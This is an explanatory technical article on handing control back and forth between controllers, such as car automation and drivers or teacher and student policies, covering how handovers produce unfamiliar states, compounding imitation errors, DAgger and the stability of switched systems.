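# How handing control back and forth creates states that neither controller was trained for

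## What passes from one controller to another at a handover

Many automated systems take turns with a second controller. When a car's automation reaches its limits, the driver takes the wheel. Pilots switch an autopilot off and on again during a flight, and a programmer may interrupt a software agent, fix something by hand and let it carry on. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this trading control. In sharing control, by contrast, both controllers act at once, as when a steering wheel pushes lightly against the driver's hands to guide a car back into its lane.

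Trading control lets a trusted controller stand by while a more capable or cheaper one handles most of the task. But two controllers that each pass every test alone can still fail when they alternate, because whichever one takes over has to start where the other stopped, and that may be a situation it would never have reached by itself.

A *controller* is whatever chooses the next action, whether a program, a trained model or a person. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. *Lecture 7* of an MIT course (Frazzoli, 2011) defines it exactly as the information at a given time that, together with the inputs from then on, uniquely determines the later outputs. A car's state includes its speed as well as its position, because two cars in the same spot at different speeds will be in different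 places a second later. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines a language-model agent as a language model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. The agent's history is the written record of the run so far. It normally holds the task, the model's own earlier text, its tool calls and their results, and the model reads it before choosing each next step.

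A *handover* is any transfer of control from one controller to another. A *takeover* moves control to the overseer or to a fallback program, and a *handback* returns it to the system that had it before. The *sender* gives up control and the *receiver* gets it. In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on automated driving and found "takeover" and "handover" used as synonyms, as names for the whole transition, and as names for opposite directions. They propose treating the two as parallel processes, in which one party gives up control while the other takes it. However, they use "receiver" to mean whoever gets the *request* for a change. When a driver demands the wheel back, they would call the automation the receiver, although the driver ends up with control.

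### One cycle of control

When a car drives itself on a motorway, the automation steers and brakes until a switching rule, the condition that decides who has control at each moment, requires a change, perhaps because the car is nearing the end of the stretch it can handle. The takeover then follows a sequence that Maggi and colleagues piece together from several standards and studies. The automation issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for a set time. The driver looks up, finds the wheel and pedals, and steers or brakes firmly enough to cross a threshold, which switches the automation off. The driver then has a limited time to deal with whatever prompted the request. The transition ends only when the driver holds the car on a steady path. When the driver later presses a button to hand control back, the automation resumes from the speed, lane position and following distance the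 driver has left it.

Control passes at one instant in this sequence, but the driver becomes ready over a longer period. The driver's attention may return to the road well before a sensor can detect any hand movement, and the driver may not drive steadily until well after the automation has disengaged. Where a handover starts and ends therefore depends partly on what the researchers chose to measure.

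The same cycle occurs entirely in software. In *AutoPILOT* (2026), a language model plays video games partly by writing programs that play for it. While a program runs, the model produces no text. It resumes, with a fresh image of the screen, on one of six events. These include the program requesting a handover and giving a reason, meeting its stopping condition or crashing, and the game waiting for a choice in a shop. The model can then keep the program, replace it or stop it. If the game is lost while a program that reacts to the game is running, the loss alone does not make the model resume. The next attempt starts at once with the program still playing, and the model gets no information about the loss until its next turn.

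### Who starts a handover and who receives one

*Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) classifies changes of control in cars by who initiates the change, who has control afterwards, and whether the change is optional or mandatory. A change is mandatory when a rule requires it or when the controller in charge can no longer do the job. The earlier *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) did not separate optional from mandatory changes, so it had four types instead of six.

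| Who starts it | Who has control afterwards | Optional or mandatory | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver | Driver | Optional | The driver switches off cruise control on a quiet motorway |
| Driver | Driver | Mandatory | The driver notices a failure that set off no warning |
| Driver | Automation | Optional | The driver switches on cruise control |
| Driver | Automation | Mandatory | The driver falls ill and gives the car control |
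| Automation | Driver | Mandatory | The automation reaches its limits and requests a takeover |
| Automation | Automation | Mandatory | The car brakes by itself when the driver fails to react |

The table has no optional row for the automation because Lu and colleagues, writing in 2016, considered a car's software to follow built-in decision rules and have no preferences of its own. Language-model agents fit this description less well. Anthropic had its model Claude classify why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped work and why users interrupted it. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of its own stops). Such stops are hard to call mandatory, since the agent could often have picked an approach and continued. Among the interruptions by users, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections. In about 14 percent,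 users had enough to proceed alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, which is a full takeover.

Lu and colleagues also separate active transitions, in which the party that starts the change takes control, from passive ones, in which the other party does. They consider passive transitions more dangerous because the receiver may be unprepared. A driver who reaches for the wheel has usually looked at the road already, whereas one who hears a takeover request may have been reading. The distinction is a sensible guide to how alert the receiver is, but a weaker guide to how familiar the situation will be. Automatic emergency braking, for example, is an active transition, yet the system has to work from whatever speed and angle an inattentive driver has left it.

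### What the receiver may find unfamiliar

The receiving controller inherits a state of the world, such as a car's speed, a robot's position or the half-edited files of a programming task, that can differ from anything it has practised on. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), an agent directs a robot arm and passes control to a learned policy for particular subtasks. When the arm started from poses in the policy's training data, the policy succeeded in 93.2 percent of trials in uncluttered test conditions. From new starting poses, some of them shifted by up to 4 centimetres, it succeeded in 83.7 percent. The system copes because the agent usually hands over close to states the policy was trained on. In 91.1 percent of first handovers, the gripper was within 40 millimetres of a training trajectory. The trials did not measure how well the policy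 performs when the gripper starts further away.

Controllers also have internal memory, which can be wrong for the moment even when the world looks ordinary. A cruise control typically sets the throttle from the present gap between the set speed and the actual speed, plus a running total of that gap over time, which engineers call the integral. Suppose the driver takes over and travels 2 metres per second below the set speed for 30 seconds, while the running total keeps growing. If the total has a weight of 0.1 and a command of 1 means full throttle, the total alone now commands

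$$0.1 \times 2 \times 30 = 6.$$

When the driver hands control back, the throttle opens fully. It stays open even after the car reaches its set speed, until the car has exceeded that speed for long enough to bring down the controller's stored total of past speed errors. The stored total alone causes this, since the road and the car are both normal. Designers prevent it by making the total follow the driver's command while the driver has control, so that the controller's output already matches that command at the switch.

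A language model's history can become outdated similarly. If a person rewrites a file while an agent waits, the agent's history has only the old version until the agent opens the file again. When one model takes over from another, it may also inherit a long record of guesses and failed attempts that it would not have produced.

A receiver can also lack knowledge of what has happened and why. A driver who looks up from a book can see that the car is slowing down without seeing the reason. When one software agent hands over to another, the missing information is often a condition on what may happen next. Suppose one agent learns that nobody may release a program until the security team has approved it, but its summary for the next agent mentions only that a security review is "in progress". The files are in order and the summary is accurate, but the receiver does not know that it must wait.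 *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies this kind of loss in 1,296 episodes. In every episode, the model had correctly recognised the blocking condition when it had the full context, so a failure to understand the rule could not explain a later lapse. For comparison, some episodes carried the condition forward directly instead of relying on a summary or a plan.

With language models, memory and knowledge are hard to separate because both sit in the same text, but problems with them need different remedies. The receiver can update a stale number or an outdated file listing by checking the current state, but that won't recover a reason the sender never wrote down.

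### Why testing each controller alone is not enough

An ordinary test starts a controller from a standard position and lets it run. Every later state in that test is one that the controller's own actions helped to produce. The resulting failure rate describes those states. If another controller would have left the system somewhere else, the test contains no trials from there and gives no estimate for it, good or bad. (The general name for a difference between the states a policy trained on and those it meets in use is covariate shift.)

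Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested whether a well-trained controller can take over from positions where a competent controller could carry on. They trained 160 agents to move four simulated robots, ten agents for each pairing of a robot with a learning algorithm, and then started each agent in the middle of other agents' runs. They took these starting positions only from high-scoring runs, at points with enough time left to play, so the positions were known to be survivable.

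Agents trained to control a humanoid robot with PPO, a widely used algorithm, failed 3.9 percent of the time when they continued from states in their own runs, and 81.6 percent of the time when they took over from other PPO agents. The agents differed only in the random numbers used in training. Lan and colleagues saw that agents tended to balance by holding the robot's upper body in a fixed posture, which varied from agent to agent. An agent taking over had to move the robot from the previous agent's posture to its own without letting it fall.

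The damage depends heavily on the system. On a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, the corresponding PPO figures were 1.0 and 3.5 percent. A poor fit between controllers therefore need not be disastrous, but the solo failure rates were low for both robots, so nobody could have used them to predict that handovers would harm the humanoid more.

Tests of the combination also need to account for how much work remains at the handover, because a better first model may simply leave less to do. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) has different models bring a task to an intermediate state, then has each of two models continue from there without being told which model came before. To control for the remaining work, its matched comparison uses only states exactly two valid actions from success and gives the second model exactly two actions. Pairing two first models with two second models gives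 four success rates. If one second model beats the other by the same margin whichever model went first, the two models' contributions simply add up. If the margin changes, the pairing itself matters, which running either model alone would not have shown.

A successful takeover test also does not cover the handback. In a takeover, the fallback or overseer starts from states that the main system produced, whereas in a handback the main system starts from states that the fallback or overseer produced. Lu and colleagues observed that driving simulator studies had dealt extensively with automation handing control to the driver, and warned against ignoring the other types of transition. They noted that automation which has had to take control from a driver could itself be unstable, depending on the circumstances.

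In an experiment with programming agents, the right handover design for one direction was the wrong one for the other. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had one model start work on a real software problem and another finish it, pairing a cheaper, weaker model with a more expensive, stronger one. They always kept the edited files but varied how much of the first model's history the second one received, which separated the state of the world from memory. They scored each arrangement by how much it closed the gap between the number of problems the weaker model solved and the number the stronger one solved.

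When the stronger model took over, removing the history raised the share of the gap closed from 47 to 64 percent for a pair of Claude models and from 36 to 84 percent for a pair of GPT models. When the weaker model took over, removing the history lowered the share from 50 to 28 percent and from 79 to 53 percent, respectively. A designer who had tested only the switch to the stronger model would have removed history that the weaker one needed. Each run contained a single switch, so these figures measure the two directions separately and not a full cycle.

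*VH-GPO* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, directly tests returning control from a teacher model to a student. The teacher takes over at some point in a task and shows that the task can still be finished from there. The method then goes back to some of the states along the teacher's path and has the student try to finish alone from each, using only the steps left in its original budget. It looks for the earliest tested state from which the student succeeds, and that state must come before the teacher has completed the task. Since a single success could be luck, the method runs fresh attempts from that state before accepting it as a handback point.

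## Why taking turns creates states that neither controller has seen

A controller's *state distribution* describes how often each state occurs while that controller is running. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it for a run of $T$ steps. If $d^t_\pi(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has chosen every earlier action, the state distribution is the average over the run:

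$$d_\pi(s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d^t_\pi(s).$$

Suppose controller A drives a car half of the time and controller B the other half. If control changes during a run, each controller starts from wherever the other stopped, so the car can repeatedly pass through states that neither controller reaches alone. The combined state distribution is therefore not generally half of A's plus half of B's, because that average gives those states no weight. The average is correct if a coin toss before each run decides which controller drives for the whole run.

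### Two controllers in one lane

Suppose a car's position in its lane ranges from 0 (the centre) to 3 (the edge), and its speed is either fast or slow. At every step, controller A sets the speed to fast and moves the car one position towards the centre. Controller B sets the speed to slow and moves the car one position towards the edge, as a fallback program might do before stopping at the roadside. Once the car reaches the centre under A, or the edge under B, it stays there. Running alone, A settles at (fast, 0) and B settles at (slow, 3). Suppose also that each controller trained only on the state where it settles.

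Now let them alternate every $k$ steps, with A going first from (slow, 3). For $k=3$, one full cycle looks like this:

| Step | Controller | State before | State after | Is the state after new to both? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | (slow, 3) | (fast, 2) | Yes |
| 2 | A | (fast, 2) | (fast, 1) | Yes |
| 3 | A | (fast, 1) | (fast, 0) | No |
| 4 | B | (fast, 0) | (slow, 1) | Yes |
| 5 | B | (slow, 1) | (slow, 2) | Yes |
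| 6 | B | (slow, 2) | (slow, 3) | No |

If $k$ is larger, the controllers spend the extra steps in their familiar states, so 4 of every $2k$ states are new to both. That is 67 percent at $k=3$ and 20 percent at $k=10$. No weighting of the two solo distributions would produce any of these four states. Switching faster doesn't solve the problem either, because at $k=2$ the car never gets back to the centre and three of the four states in the cycle are new.

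The count is higher if we include states that are new to the controller taking over but familiar to the other. A begins each turn at (slow, 3), which was in B's training but not in A's. Three of A's $k$ decisions in each turn therefore fall outside its training, which is all of them at $k=3$ and 30 percent at $k=10$. Both speeds are normal, so a monitor that checked only speed would not detect the new combination of a fast car close to the edge.

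In *SkillWeave*, Tamura, Dong and colleagues (2026) observed a similar loss on a real robot arm and hand. They trained separate policies for the parts of three tasks, such as picking up a kettle, opening its lid and putting it down again. If handovers caused no extra failures, the success rate for a whole task should be about the product of the rates for its parts. That product averaged 30 percent across the three tasks. When each policy started where the previous one had stopped, only 3 of 60 runs succeeded (5 percent). The researchers then changed only the end of each sender's turn, so that the sender's policy generated several possible movements and the system carried out the one that would end nearest to the opening states of the receiver's training demonstrations. With this change, 16 of 60 runs succeeded (27 percent). The rates are rough, with only twenty runs per task, but the policies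 were the same in both conditions, so the states at the handovers probably explain most of the loss.

Alternation may also fail because the controllers' plans conflict, which is a separate problem from unfamiliar states. In *SAC-MoE*, D'Souza, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) trained one simulated driving policy for each of two ways a car might respond to steering and acceleration, then tested the pair in an area where the response depended on the car's location. The switching rule had perfect information and always activated the matching policy. Over 200 runs, the pair still earned less reward than the first policy alone, even though that policy had never trained for how the car responded in part of the area. In the worst case, the car got stuck at a boundary while control flipped back and forth, a form of instability also studied in switching theory. D'Souza and colleagues attribute the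 poor result to conflicting plans, because each policy was following a path that the next switch cut short.

### How errors build up over a run

A single controller can reach states it wasn't trained on even without a handover. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert from recordings of the states the expert reached. When the policy is used, its own actions determine which states it reaches, and these can differ from the recorded ones. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound as a result, and that the guarantee on performance worsens with the square of the task's length.

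To state the result exactly, let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that a mistake can affect. Suppose a learner never recovers after leaving the expert's path, and its chance of a first mistake is $\varepsilon$ at every step. The extra cost is then at most $\varepsilon(T+(T-1)+\dots+1)$, or about $T^2\varepsilon/2$. If the mistakes are all concentrated at the start, the extra cost can reach the full $T^2\varepsilon$. For $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound allows an extra cost of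 10, although the learner would average only 0.1 mistakes per run if it stayed in the expert's states. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that the cost does grow this way in some problems.

A handover can put the receiver in the same position as a learner that has just made its first mistake, even if the receiver has made none. In imitation learning, the policy has a small probability of leaving its familiar states at each step, whereas in the lane example the receiver starts every turn outside its familiar states.

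A better guarantee is possible if the learner makes few errors in the states that it reaches itself. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the error rate in those states. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and finishes the run. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon.$$

The quantity $u$ measures how well the expert copes with a takeover. If the expert returns to its usual path within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. With $u=3$ and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 0.3 instead of 10. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost can again grow quadratically. Some condition of this kind is necessary. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without additional assumptions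 no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training.

### What DAgger covers and what it leaves out

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to give a policy a low error rate in its own states. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The current policy performs the task. In early rounds the expert may choose the action at a random fraction of steps, so that a poor policy does not spend its time in irrelevant states.
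3. For every state that occurred, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there, whatever the learner actually did.
4. The next policy trains on these new pairs together with all the earlier ones.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

After roughly $uT$ rounds, with enough runs in each, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the lowest average error any single policy could achieve on the states from all the rounds.

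DAgger deals with states that the learner reaches through its own mistakes. But if the learner always runs alone in step 2, the data leave out the states that another controller would hand it. Suppose A trained this way, starting each run in the centre of the lane. Every round would produce only (fast, 0), so the expert would never say what A should do at (slow, 3), however many rounds there were. The random expert actions in step 2 add some variety, but they reflect the expert's behaviour, not B's, and the guarantee requires their average share to shrink to zero over the rounds. Human-gated forms of DAgger, in which a person decides when to take over during training, do collect states from around the handovers.

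*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a case of the same gap in a simulated humanoid robot. The walking policy controlled 11 joints in the legs and waist, while separate drives positioned the arms and neck. One version trained with the arms fixed in a single position, so it had never encountered any other. When the drives later held an arm out sideways, the robot fell, its tilt reading rising from 0.24 to 0.97 in two seconds. The arm put a steady sideways load on the hip-roll joint, which already carries the heaviest load in walking. This is shared control, but the cause, a state missing from the policy's training, also applies to traded control.

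Bora's remedy is to move the arms during training, using rest poses, scripted sequences at varying speeds and random poses. The walking policy observes the positions and velocities of the arm joints but not the arm commands, so it doesn't matter whether a script, a human operator or another controller is moving the arms. A later training stage with fast arm movements lowered the peak tilt during the fastest sequence from 0.34 to 0.21. All of these results come from one training run in simulation, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common such falls are.

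Training the receiver on the states it will inherit can also cause problems, because a policy that learns to start from a wider range of states often ends in a wider range, leaving the next policy with even more to cover. In *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) chained policies that assemble furniture in simulation. An existing method that trained each policy on the end states of the one before it succeeded 0 percent of the time on a chair and 59 percent on a table. Lee and colleagues added a reward for finishing close to states from which the next policy could succeed, and the rates rose to 56 and 87 percent. Two controllers that take turns form a loop instead of a chain, so retraining A on B's end states changes where A stops and therefore where B has to start.

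### How far a second controller can shift the distribution

The size of the shift depends on how often the second controller acts and how differently it behaves. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, derive a bound for a student policy $\pi_s$ and a teacher policy $\pi_t$ that takes over in certain states. The two together make up a mixed policy $\pi_b$, and

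$$\sum_s\bigl|d_{\pi_b}(s)-d_{\pi_s}(s)\bigr|\;\le\;\beta\,\bar D\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $d_{\pi_b}$ and $d_{\pi_s}$ are the state distributions of the mixed policy and of the student alone. Later steps count for less here: step $t$ has a weight proportional to $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.
- The left-hand side adds up, over all states, the difference in how often each one occurs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that have no state in common.
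- $\bar D$ is the average disagreement between the teacher and the student over the states that the mixed policy visits. Their disagreement in one state is the difference in how likely they are to choose each action, added up over all actions, so it also lies between 0 and 2.
- $\beta$ is the share of the total disagreement that falls in states where the teacher has control. If the two disagreed equally everywhere, it would simply be the fraction of the time that the teacher has control.

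The proof first shows that the gap between any two policies' state distributions is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times their average disagreement about actions. It then applies this bound to the mixed policy and the student. These two policies act identically wherever the student has control, so only the states where the teacher has control contribute to the disagreement, and $\beta$ represents their share.

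Xue and colleagues apply the result to a student that trains alongside a teacher and later works alone. The distance is the same in both directions, so the bound also covers a student that trained alone and later works alongside a teacher. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, restate the bound for a human driver and an automated driving policy. In that case, a designer can only estimate the bound's right-hand side, because nobody can write down a driver's action probabilities. Huang and colleagues warn that fatigue and distraction make human performance vary.

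In practice the bound is often too loose to help. The distance can never exceed 2, so a bound of 2 or more gives no information. Xue and colleagues used $\gamma=0.99$, which makes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ equal to 99, and set their thresholds to keep the average intervention rate below 5 percent. If the teacher acted in 5 percent of steps and the two policies disagreed completely there, the bound would be

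$$99\times0.05\times2=9.9,$$

almost five times the largest possible distance. With complete disagreement, it becomes informative only when the teacher acts in less than about 1 percent of steps.

Ross and colleagues have a similar result for an expert that acts at random times. If the expert chooses the action with probability $p$ at each step, the distance is at most $2Tp$, because the chance that the expert acts at all during the run is at most $Tp$. This bound is useful only if the expert acts less than once per run on average. Both results are therefore useful for rare corrections but not for controllers that regularly take turns.

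Even a tight bound on the shift would not measure harm, because the receiver may easily handle the states that a large shift leads to, yet crash in a single state that a tiny shift includes.

### Why takeovers start from harder states

Takeovers do not happen at random moments. An overseer usually steps in where the other controller is failing or about to fail, so the receiver starts from harder states than a random sample would contain. Suppose 5 percent of all states are hard, and the overseer takes over in 60 percent of the hard states and 1 percent of the easy ones. The share of takeovers that start in a hard state is then

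$$\frac{0.05\times0.60}{0.05\times0.60+0.95\times0.01}\approx 0.76.$$

If the fallback controller fails in 20 percent of hard states and 1 percent of easy ones, it would fail in about 2 percent of tests started from randomly chosen states but in about 15 percent of actual takeovers.

The strength of this selection depends on the switching rule, and Xue and colleagues compare two. Under an action-based rule, the teacher takes over when the student is unlikely to choose the teacher's action. Under a value-based rule, the teacher takes over only when the student's action is predicted to lead to a clearly worse long-term result. If the student is about to overtake a slow car that the teacher would follow, the action-based rule triggers a takeover although nothing is wrong, whereas the value-based rule lets the student overtake if that is predicted to go well. A well-targeted rule will therefore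 tend to cause fewer takeovers, but a larger share of them will come at difficult moments. Both rules also act before the student's bad action takes effect, which leaves the teacher more room to respond than a rule that waits for visible trouble.

The relay tests with simulated humanoids took every starting position from a high-scoring run, so they did not cover takeovers from a struggling controller. In those takeovers, the new controller would face states that are difficult as well as unfamiliar.

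Selection can also make a good fallback look bad. A main controller that fails in 3 percent of all states might fail in half of the states where takeovers occur, so a fallback that fails in 15 percent of takeovers could still be the better controller in those states. A fair comparison has to start both controllers from the same takeover states.

Handbacks, by contrast, tend to give the main controller easier states than average, because an overseer usually returns control once things have calmed down. Those states can still be unfamiliar. When A receives a slow car at the edge of the lane, nothing is going wrong, but A has never driven slowly.

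### When the shift does no harm

New states are harmless if they are not themselves dangerous and the receiver acts sensibly in them. If A is a hand-written program that steers towards the centre from every position, it needs only three steps to return to its usual positions. A learned policy may also recover if it generalises well or if the system tolerates mistakes, as the four-legged robot did in the relay tests. Longer turns reduce the share of time spent in new states, which is $2/k$ in the lane example, but they don't make individual handovers easier, because each one still passes through two states that are new to both controllers.

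Sometimes there is no shift, because both controllers would have passed through the same states anyway. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested changing a simulated robot's instruction in the middle of a task. The same trained policy under a new instruction is in effect a second controller. When the new instruction kept the object but changed its destination, a policy called $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in all 48 trials with a switch at or before step 40. The arm approaches the object in the same way wherever the object is going. When the new instruction named a different object, the policy succeeded in only 12 of 48 trials after a switch at step 20, and in 7 of 48 after a switch at step 40.

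In a separate set of trials with two identical bowls, late switches to the other bowl almost always failed. In 72 percent of them the robot finished the old task, and in most of the rest it froze. During training, the arm had often been near the first bowl, but only with the instruction to fetch that bowl. Like the fast car near the edge, the robot faced a new combination of familiar conditions.

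Li and colleagues also measured the distance between the gripper's position when the policy resumed under the new instruction and its positions in successful runs of the new task. Of the handovers within 3 centimetres, 88 percent succeeded, compared with 3 percent of those beyond 15 centimetres. These figures pool 1,360 trials of several methods, so some of the difference could be due to the methods. But distance does seem to matter, because successes rose from 2 to 149 out of 160 when a separate program moved the arm to a familiar position for the new task before returning control to the unchanged policy.

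A familiar starting state is still not enough if every way forward from it leads somewhere unfamiliar. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, propose a measure that looks ahead. Let $P(s,a)$ be the density of the training data at state $s$ and action $a$, so that $-\log P(s,a)$ is large for unusual combinations. They define

$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\;\max_{t\ge0}\;\bigl[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\bigr].$$

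The maximum selects the most unusual moment in a future trajectory, and the minimum selects the later actions that keep that moment as ordinary as possible. Checking only the present state would allow a handover just before the system leaves the training data for good, but checking $G$ would prevent it. Kang and colleagues developed the measure for a single learned controller, and they caution that a policy can be inaccurate even in familiar states. The minimum also applies only if the controller takes the actions that keep the trajectory ordinary, and a receiver trained only to finish its task may not.

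## Switching between an advanced controller and a safe fallback

Most of the failures described so far involved learned policies in states they had not trained on. Two controllers can also fail together even when each one responds well in every possible state. Control engineers study this problem as the stability of switched systems, which are systems whose rule of motion changes whenever control passes from one controller to another. They call a controller *stable* if it keeps the system near its target after a small disturbance and eventually brings it back.

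### Two stable controllers that fail together

Branicky (1995), in *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, gives an example with two quantities, $x$ and $y$, which measure how far a system is from its target at (0, 0). When controller $i$ has control, they change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}=A_i\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1&1\\-10&-0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1&10\\-1&-0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

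Either controller alone moves the point clockwise around the target in a shrinking spiral. One full turn takes about 2.0 time units and brings the point 18 percent closer. Controller 1 produces an elliptical spiral about 3.2 times as tall as it is wide, and controller 2 produces one stretched horizontally by the same ratio.

Suppose the switching rule activates controller 2 in the first and third quadrants, where $x$ and $y$ have the same sign, and controller 1 in the other two. Starting from (0, 1), controller 2 carries the point along its wide ellipse to the horizontal axis, which takes about 0.5 time units. The distance from the target is then

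$$\sqrt{10}\times e^{-0.1\times 0.497}\approx 3.0.$$

The square root comes from the shape of the ellipse, and the exponential is the shrinkage along the way. Controller 1 then takes over and carries the point along its tall ellipse to the vertical axis, at a distance of about 9.1. After a full turn the distance is about 82. Each controller hands over at the furthest point of its ellipse, which is the nearest point of the other's, so the distance keeps growing.

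Exchanging the quadrants makes the distance shrink instead, to about 0.30 of its value in each quarter turn and less than 1 percent in a full turn, which is far faster than with either controller alone. Branicky also shows that the pair is stable if a straight line through the target separates the two controllers' areas. Each controller then acts for exactly half a turn, which moves the point to the opposite side of the target and 9 percent closer to it. Only the switching rule differs among the three cases.

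### Checking a switching rule with Lyapunov functions

Engineers usually prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*. It assigns a number to every state, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and which keeps falling while the controller is running. It works like a measure of stored energy. For Branicky's pair, suitable functions are

$$V_1=10x^2+y^2,\qquad V_2=x^2+10y^2.$$

Under its own controller, each function falls at a rate of 0.2 times its current value.

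If a single function decreases under both controllers, it is a *common* Lyapunov function, and no switching rule can make the pair unstable. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, explain that the converse also holds for linear systems such as this one: if a pair is stable under every switching rule, a common function exists, though it may have a complicated shape. They give a pair that is stable under every rule but has no common quadratic function, so failing to find a quadratic one does not prove that switching is dangerous. Branicky's pair has no common function of any shape, because the quadrant rule makes it unstable.

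A designer can still prove that a particular rule is safe by giving each controller its own function. Under Branicky's condition, the system stays near its target if each controller's function is never higher at the start of that controller's turn than it was at the start of its previous turn. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gave an earlier, stricter version that compared the start of each turn with the end of the previous one. Controller 1's function, $V_1$, is 82 times larger each time controller 1 regains control under the quadrant rule, but a third smaller each time under the straight-line rule.

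Such functions can be hard to find by hand. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains neural networks to find them, and one test uses a similar pair with no common function. In that test, control can change only inside two small squares, one for each direction of switching. The networks certified the pair as stable under this rule. But with the example's numbers, once controller 2 takes over in one square, it can never carry the point as far out as the other square, so the certificate covers only runs with at most two switches.

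Branicky also applied this kind of analysis to a scheme common in aircraft, which switches between a controller that tracks commands and another that holds the aircraft near a fixed angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engineers had previously checked the scheme's stability only through extensive simulation, but Branicky proved it for a realistic set of cases.

### How slowly control has to alternate

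Another way to protect a pair of stable controllers is to make them switch less often. A *dwell time* is a minimum length for every turn. Requiring it of every single turn is stricter than necessary, because the system can absorb a few quick switches if calmer periods follow. An *average dwell time* $\tau_a$ allows this. Lin and Antsaklis define it by limiting the number of switches $N(t)$ up to time $t$:

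$$N(t)\le N_0+\frac{t}{\tau_a}.$$

The constant $N_0$, called the chatter bound, is the number of extra switches that may come in quick succession.

Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), proved that switching among stable linear systems is stable if it is slow enough on average. The argument keeps track of the Lyapunov function of whichever controller is active. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which this value falls between switches. Let $\mu$ be the largest factor by which one controller's function can exceed the other's in the same state, so that the value can rise by at most this factor at a switch. Then

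$$V(t)\le \mu^{N(t)}e^{-\lambda t}V(0)\le \mu^{N_0}e^{-(\lambda-\ln\mu/\tau_a)\,t}\,V(0).$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero if $\tau_a>\ln\mu/\lambda$. For Branicky's pair, $\mu=10$ and $\lambda=0.2$, so the bound is

$$\frac{\ln 10}{0.2}\approx 11.5\text{ time units}.$$

The quadrant rule switches about every 0.5 time units, which is 23 times too fast to satisfy it.

The bound is generally cautious because it assumes that every switch does the greatest possible damage, but for this pair it is almost exact. If control changes every 11.42 time units, the point can make five and three-quarter turns under each controller and reach the worst place for a switch every time, so its distance grows by 0.9 percent from one switch to the next. If control changes every 0.99 time units instead, the point makes exactly half a turn under each controller, and the system converges from any starting point.

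Less frequent switching is not always safer, and a successful test at one switching interval is weak evidence of safety at another. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) proves that a system can be stable under every repeating pattern of switches without being stable under arbitrary ones, so even testing every repeating pattern would not be enough.

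The dwell-time theorem guarantees that the system eventually converges, but with $N_0=3$ the bound allows the Lyapunov value of Branicky's pair to rise a thousandfold first. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, point out that a robot may follow its path stably and still swing far enough to hit an obstacle. The theorem also assumes that every controller is stable by itself. Lin and Antsaklis note that an unstable controller can cause instability if it keeps control too long or gets it too often. A learned controller usually has no proof of stability, so a designer cannot use the theorem to calculate a safe dwell time for it.

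### Chattering and hysteresis

If a single threshold decides both the takeover and the handback, control can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call *chattering*. Suppose a fallback takes over when a robot is 1 metre from its path and gives back control as soon as the robot is closer than that. If the main controller keeps moving the robot outwards and the system checks its position every 0.05 seconds, control can change 20 times a second. Sensor noise can have the same effect when the robot is standing still at the threshold.

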